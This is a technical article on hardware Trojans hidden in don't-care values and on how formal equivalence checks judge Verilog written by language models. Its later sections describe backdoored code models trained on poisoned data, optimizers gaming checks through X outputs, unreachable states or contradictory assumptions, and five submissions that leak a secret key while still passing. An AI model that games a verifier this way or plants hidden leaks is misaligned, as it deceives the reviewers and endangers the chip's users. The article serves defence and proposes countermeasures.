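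The researchers used a larger circuit of this type to build a backdoor into an open-source processor. The backdoor added a net 12 lines of code and let an ordinary program take full control of the machine. The processor passed the official certification tests for its instruction set, and UCI didn't flag the backdoor. The researchers first had to add one instruction to the tests, because the backdoor used it and the original tests never ran it. They argue that an attacker could easily have chosen a different one.

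More testing makes UCI worse at finding Trojans, because UCI stops flagging two signals once a test makes them differ. Each extra test can remove flags but not add them, although it also increases the chance of triggering a backdoor by accident. Sturton and colleagues tried several repairs to UCI, such as breaking the circuit down into simpler gates, and found circuits that evaded each one.

This backdoor breaks the processor's specification, so an equivalence check against clean RTL could find it. Sturton and colleagues say a formal proof of the logic that controls privileged mode would also have been enough to find it. For Hu's Trojan, the proof succeeds, so detection depends on other signs. Unused logic would seem to be an obvious one.

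Searching for individual signals that rarely switch is also unreliable. If one wire carried p AND q, it would always be 0, and a detector would flag it. Hu and colleagues keep p and q separate, and each of them switches often. Synthesis tools for custom chips typically combine them into one wire, which exposes the Trojan, so engineers should analyze the synthesized netlist as well as the RTL. FPGA tools, however, can put all the Trojan's logic into a lookup table, so no such wire exists.

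### Table entries that no test reaches

The lookup table that hides the wire can also reveal the Trojan. A four-input table stores 16 output bits, one for each input combination. *Design for Assurance* describes a method that simulates the FPGA netlist with random inputs and records which entries the circuit reads. The method flags a table if some entries stay unread even as the simulation gets longer. This detects combinations of signal values that never occur, even when each signal switches normally.

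The researchers tried the method on the AES core with Hu's Trojan and on an RSA core in which a similar Trojan leaks the private key one bit at a time.

| Design and FPGA type | Clock cycles until the count settled | Tables flagged | Tables with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES top module, Xilinx | 100 | 128 | 128 |
| AES top module, Intel | 150 | 128 | 128 |
| Whole AES design, Xilinx | 800 | 128 | 128 |
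| RSA top module, Xilinx | more than 400,000 | 1,113 | 1 |
| RSA top module, Intel | 2,000,000 | 2,252 | 1 |

On the AES core, the method correctly flagged one table for each bit of the ciphertext and nothing else. Every signal in both AES top modules had switched within 500 cycles, so a search for inactive signals would have found nothing.

The false alarms that make the RSA result look much worse have simple causes. In the Xilinx netlist, 1,024 of the 1,113 tables had an input from the reset signal, which stayed constant after the simulation started, and another 88 had inputs that nothing drove. An engineer could filter out both groups and be left with the Trojan. The same is true of the Intel netlist.

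Other designs may be harder to check. Impossible input patterns are common in ordinary logic, so a design could produce a long list of harmless tables that no simple filter removes. Hu also helped design all the don't-care Trojans in these tests, so the method has not yet been tried on one from an independent attacker.

After the simulation, the method tries to prove that the unread combinations can't occur. For the AES Trojan, the first two attempts failed because the solver let the registers hold any values and found a case in which both signals were 1. The proof succeeded only after the researchers had traced the signals back through two sets of registers. With an X assignment, such a proof is reassuring because it means that the X can stay. Here, however, it confirms that the condition can't occur in normal operation, as a satisfiability Trojan requires. The table is suspicious because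 its output would depend on the key if the condition did occur.

The researchers also propose a repair, since the owner of an FPGA can rewrite its lookup tables. They keep the entries that the simulation read and flip the others. They demonstrated this on a Trojan with a single trigger signal, where flipping the unread entries keeps the trigger at 0. This repair would not work for the AES Trojan. The table below gives the stored bits for each combination of the normal output y and the key bit k.

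| p and q | yk = 11 | yk = 10 | yk = 01 | yk = 00 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | y |
| both 1, with the Trojan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | k |
| both 1, after flipping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | NOT k |
| both 1, after copying the first row | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | y |

After flipping, a fault would make the chip output the inverted key, which an attacker could invert again. Copying the entries from the normal case instead removes k from the table. An equivalence check would pass both repairs for the same reason it passed the Trojan.

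The method can miss a Trojan if its trigger signals lead to different tables. It also isn't suited to observability Trojans, because their conditions occur in normal operation, so the simulation reads the entries involved. For these Trojans, Hu and colleagues suggest information-flow tracking that follows the secret even through unreachable states.

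## Circuits written by a language model and judged by an equivalence check

Language models now write Verilog, but their code often compiles and still computes the wrong result, so researchers need an automatic way to judge thousands of modules. Most use simulation tests, but a growing number use a formal equivalence check against a reference. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes this use of equivalence checking as more common than using language models to help with the check itself, which it calls relatively immature.

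Tests and formal equivalence checks can give very different results. For *NotSoTiny*, Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) removed single modules from designs submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a program that manufactures small open-source chips. They had 11 open models write the missing modules from the surrounding code. In a trial with three of the models, 95 to 97% of the code that compiled passed the designs' own tests. In the formal check, the best of the 11 models matched the original in only 23.4% of the 1,114 tasks. The designs' tests were weak, with a median of one assertion per project.

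The formal check is the better way to judge these circuits, but what a pass means still depends on how the checker treats X, what state it starts the registers in and how many cycles it covers.

### What three pipelines check

| | Yubeaton and colleagues | Ghorab and colleagues | Shi and Gao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the check | label training data, score models | score models | reward a model during training |
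| Checker | Yosys, miter and SAT solver | Yosys, equiv_simple and equiv_induct | EQY |
| Treatment of X | option for unknown values is off | not stated | not stated |
| Starting state | all registers at 0 | assumes comparable reset states | not stated |
| Depth | 50 steps | induction over up to 30 cycles | not stated |
| Source of the reference | public code, partly machine-generated | Tiny Tapeout designs | GPT-4 |
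| False passes | none in 50 passes read by hand | not reported | not reported |

*VeriThoughts* (Yubeaton, Nakkab and colleagues, 2025) started from existing Verilog modules. Google's Gemini wrote a question for each module, and DeepSeek-R1 answered it with new Verilog. Yosys then compared the new module with the original. This produced about 20,000 labeled training examples and 291 questions for scoring other models. *VeriInteresting* (2026) uses this benchmark for formal checking alongside a simulation benchmark.

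The published script starts all registers at 0 and follows both circuits for 50 steps. It also turns the clock into an ordinary input, so each clock cycle takes two steps and the check covers about 25 cycles. An eight-bit counter that should run to 255 but returns to 0 after 100 would pass, because neither it nor the correct counter would reach 100 during the check. Starting every register at 0 can also hide a bug in a register that the reset doesn't set.

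According to YosysHQ's manual page for *sat*, the solver models X only if the user turns on an option. This script doesn't turn it on, so the solver presumably treats each X as a fixed value. If that value is 0, a correct module fails when it outputs 1 in an unspecified case, and a module that outputs X where the reference requires 0 passes.

A human expert read 100 of the results and found no errors in the 50 passes, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%. Passing modules tended to be short, at around 24 lines. Of the 50 failures, 33 came from a question that misdescribed the original, eight from DeepSeek's code and nine from both. In one case, the original register had a synchronous reset, but Gemini's question specified an asynchronous one, which DeepSeek implemented. The check exposed Gemini's mistake because Gemini hadn't written the original.

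The label was a poor filter for training data. A model trained on passing examples solved 75.5% of the benchmark at the first attempt, while one trained on failing examples, with DeepSeek's code as the answer, solved 82.8%. The failing examples were longer and probably harder, and most of DeepSeek's answers to them did what the question asked.

Ghorab and colleagues say their induction starts by proving that both designs agree from reset, and they list as a limitation bugs that take more than 30 cycles to appear. According to YosysHQ, however, equiv_induct assumes this initial agreement. It would catch the faulty counter but could miss a difference in the first cycles after reset. A higher limit lets more proofs succeed, but it can also lengthen the period in which the proof assumes that the designs agree.

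Before they scored any model, the researchers compared each reference with itself and kept only the 1,114 out of 3,062 that passed. They don't explain why the others failed. The failures may include modules that depend on unknown values, in which case the benchmark underrepresents the circuits where those values matter most.

*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) used the check in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Code that didn't compile scored zero, code with matching inputs and outputs received part of the reward, and code that passed EQY received the maximum. GPT-4 wrote the problem descriptions, the reference modules and the tests. The researchers kept examples that compiled, passed GPT-4's tests and were accepted by a grading model.

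Saying only that EQY was used doesn't fully describe the check, because users choose the proof methods, which EQY tries in order (YosysHQ, 2023). It also matters which design is the reference, because EQY accepts any value only where the reference has an X. If a pipeline loaded the model's code as the reference, a module that output X everywhere would earn the full reward. Nothing suggests that Shi and Gao made this mistake, but their paper doesn't contain enough detail to rule it out. Their trained model solved 68.9% of the problems in a simulation benchmark within five attempts, compared with 54.2% for the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't measure how many of EQY's passes were correct.

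Other projects use equivalence checks in similar ways. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) generates the checks automatically and uses them to select training data and reward the model. *FormalRTL* (2026) uses a software program as the reference and counterexamples to guide automatic debugging. *Veri-Sure* (2026) builds a miter from the model's design and a specification module, then runs it in YosysHQ's property checker. This checker gives each X an arbitrary value, so no fixed output can match an X in the specification module. The module's writer therefore has to choose a definite output for every case that would otherwise be left open.

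### An ordinary model and an optimizer

An ordinary language model fills in whatever the request leaves out. Yubeaton and colleagues observed this in the nine failures where both the question and the code were wrong. Typically, the question omitted a detail of the original circuit and DeepSeek made one up. The equivalence check caught the made-up detail because the original had a definite value there. If the original had contained an X instead, a consistency comparison would have accepted any value.

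For a language model that writes circuits, the gap that matters is the reachable external don't care. Filling it with a definite value is safer than leaving an X in one respect, because simulation then uses the same value as the chip. But the model may choose a formula that happens to include a secret, as a logic minimizer can. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

Rewarding a model for small circuits can train it to remove logic that the equivalence check ignores. *ChipSeek* (2025) trains a model with a reward that combines correctness in simulation with speed, power and area. *ARES* (2026) uses language-model agents to improve existing RTL and requires each result to pass a sequential equivalence check in JasperGold. Neither trains a model on both a formal verdict and area, but doing so would be a small step. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*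 (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can reward wrong behavior whenever the grader accepts incorrect code.

Unreachable states are the gap this optimizer has the most incentive to exploit. One of the three test designs in *ARES* is the control unit of an AES core. If an agent deleted the recovery transitions from such a state machine, the circuit would get smaller and still pass a sequential check. There is no evidence that an agent has done this, but ordinary synthesis tools already do. A second gap comes after the RTL check, because *ARES* tests the synthesized netlist only in simulation.

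### Models with a backdoor

A backdoored model writes normal code unless a particular word or pattern appears in the request. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can add examples to a model's training data but can't change the training itself. This is realistic because hardware-code models learn from public repositories that anyone can contribute to.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on public Verilog and made 4 to 5% of the examples malicious. For a memory module, for example, they combined 95 clean examples with four or five malicious ones. They ran five case studies with ten designs each. They didn't run an equivalence check, so the last column of the table gives the result expected from a complete check against a correct reference.

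| Trigger | Circuit | Malicious change | Equivalence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "arithmetic" in the request | adder | slower circuit, same sums | pass |
| "simple" and "secure", from a comment | priority encoder | wrong output for one input pattern | fail |
| "robust" in the module name | arbiter for a shared resource | fixed grant for one pattern of requests | fail |
| "writefifo" as a signal name | FIFO | loses one particular data value | fail |
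| "negedge" in the code | memory | wrong data at one address | fail |

On a standard simulation benchmark, the backdoored models for the arbiter and the FIFO scored 97% and 95% as high as the clean model. Mankali and colleagues conclude that the benchmark can't detect the malicious code, but they also note that it puts little emphasis on rare words, so it probably gave the models few occasions to produce such code. The scores therefore show that a backdoor can leave ordinary performance almost intact, not that the altered arbiter or FIFO would pass the tests.

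The paper says that the trigger reliably produced the malicious memory module but gives no success rate. Removing all comments from the training data, as a defense against triggers in comments, reduced the model's score by a factor of 1.62.

The adder example shows that a functional comparison reveals little about a circuit's quality. An equivalence check against a correct adder would accept the backdoored model's circuit and reject the clean model's. The backdoored model's adder is correct but slow, so only a timing or area comparison would expose it. The clean model's adder has a bug, at least as printed. It adds each carry one position too far to the left, so 1 + 1 gives 4.

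Mankali and colleagues expect chip designers to compare generated code with their own reference models, and suggest that attackers could respond with rare triggers. Rare triggers can evade simulation, but to pass a complete equivalence check, the malicious logic would have to use a gap such as a don't care or an unreachable state, and none of the malicious changes described in the paper uses one.

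No published work appears to show a language model using don't cares to hide logic, whether because of a backdoor, as a result of training or on request. In related work, *TrojanLoC* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write Trojans for a collection of more than 17,000 designs to train detectors, and *RTLGuard* (2026) proposes a defense for poisoned models. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few people seem to have looked. An attacker could put Fern's published examples into training data as easily as the altered arbiter.

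### When the model writes the X or the reference

Trojans that use X's exploit X's already in the reference design, but a language model can add new X's to the circuit it writes. If the checker treats X as a don't-care in both designs, a module that assigns X to every output matches any reference, and synthesis can reduce it to almost nothing. A model rewarded for passing the check and for small area would score very well by writing such a module.

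A consistency comparison prevents this, but still accepts an X where the reference has one too. That X matters at the next step, when the model's RTL becomes the reference for the netlist. It then gives the synthesis tool, and anyone who alters the netlist, the same freedom to choose either value. Banning the letter x from the RTL isn't enough, because missing resets, undriven wires, out-of-range array indices and synthesis comments such as "parallel_case" can have the same effect.

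The model may also write the reference. With GPT-4's references, the reward trains a model to repeat any mistake the filters missed, because a correct module would fail against a faulty reference. Gemini's mistake about the reset would have gone unnoticed if Gemini had also written the original register.

Proofs written by a model have the same limitation. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), a language model writes circuits in Lean, a language whose checker verifies mathematical proofs. The model completed equivalence proofs for 19 of 30 problems. Lean's checker makes a false proof very unlikely, but the paper calls the results correct "relative to their stated Lean specifications", so a person still has to read the specification.

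Assumptions call for the same suspicion, because a model can add one that hides faults. If it assumes that the reset signal is always on, both circuits stay in their starting state and most faults disappear from the comparison. If two assumptions contradict each other, no possible inputs remain, so every proof succeeds. A model can add such assumptions without intending harm, since an extra assumption is often the easiest way to make a failing proof pass.

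### A checking procedure on four lines of Verilog

The following reference compares a guess, d, with a secret, k:

```
module lock(input clk, rst, input [7:0] d, k, output reg [1:0] n, output q);
  always @(posedge clk) n <= (rst || n == 2) ? 0 : n + 1;
  assign q = (n == 0) ? 0 : (n == 2) ? (d == k) : 1'bx;
endmodule
```

The counter n repeatedly runs from 0 to 2, and the result q is valid when n is 2. The X covers n = 1, which occurs in every round, and n = 3, which never occurs after a reset. A language model writing its own version of this module might submit any of the five below. All five pass a sequential consistency check, including the one that supplies its own assumption.

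| What the model submits | What catches it |
|---|---|
| q is X when n is 1 or 3 | a ban on X in submissions |
| q shows a bit of k when n isn't 0, and the model assumes that rst is always 1 | independent assumptions |
| q shows a bit of k when n is 1 | a fixed value in the reference |
| q shows a bit of k when n is 3 | a fixed value in the reference, with n free |
| q shows a bit of k if n is 0 and 2 at once | redundancy removal |

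**Submissions should not contain X.** A script rejects the first submission in seconds, and the model then has to choose definite values. The script should also reject undriven wires and synthesis comments that create don't cares. Missing resets need an engineer's judgment, since many are harmless. The ban can increase circuit area, though probably by no more than the 8% measured in the control module of the elliptic-curve processor. This step needs no new specification.

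**The engineers responsible for the rest of the chip have to set the reset and the assumptions independently**, because they know which inputs the module will receive. For the lock, they could require rst to be 1 at the first clock tick and leave every other input free, along with the value of n before that tick. The comparison should start after that tick. They should then use the tool to search for an example in which n reaches 2. No such example exists under the model's assumption. The computer time is negligible, but writing assumptions for a module with a complicated bus interface can take days.

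**List every X in the reference, then prove it unreachable or replace it.** One way to find the X's that matter is Turpin's comparison of two copies of the same design. According to Tech Design Forum's *Comparing your design to itself*, a sequential comparison of this kind finds problems with unknown values that gate-level simulation would reveal only much later. The two copies of the lock differ when n is 1, so the owner of the specification has to choose a value. Zero costs nothing here. If n₁ is the upper bit of n, the smallest circuit for the original reference is

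q = n₁ AND (d = k),

which already outputs 0 when n is 1.

A property checker can prove that n is never 3, so the X for that case could stay if k weren't secret. Replacing it with 0 too is better, because a fault could set n to 3. The equivalence check then has to leave n free instead of starting from reset. This adds one gate input, NOT n₀, to the lock. In a larger design, most of the effort goes into the analysis, which took about a day for the elliptic-curve processor.

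An information-flow check tests whether the secret k influences the outputs. It compares two copies of the submission that differ only in k, and their outputs must agree unless n is 2. This catches a leak at n = 1 even if the reference still has an X there, and a leak at n = 3 if n is free. The check is especially useful when a model wrote the reference, because it doesn't depend on the reference being right. A security engineer has to name the secret and say when it may affect an output. The solver does a comparable amount of work to an equivalence check. Neither check reports that an attacker can find the secret of a correct lock in at most 256 guesses, so someone has to specify a longer secret or a limit on attempts.

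**Resynthesis with redundancy removal** can delete the hidden logic in the last submission in the table, because both conditions depend on the same two bits of n. None of the earlier steps rejects this submission, since it computes the same function as a correct lock. Resynthesis takes computer time, and engineers have to repeat the equivalence and timing checks afterwards. They also have to list the safeguards that the optimizer must keep. Otherwise, an optimizer that uses the fact that n is never 3 would remove the NOT n₀ that the team has just added. Resynthesis is less reliable on larger circuits, as shown by the observability Trojans that survived in Hu's benchmarks.

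In a training pipeline, the reset, the assumptions and the X's in the reference need attention only once per reference. The ban on X and the information-flow check must be applied to every submission, and resynthesis can wait until someone plans to manufacture the circuit. A set of thousands of model-written references has no owner who can decide what each X should be, so the practical choice is probably to drop every reference with a reachable X. The model then gets no reward for exploiting these cases, but it also gets no practice with incomplete specifications.
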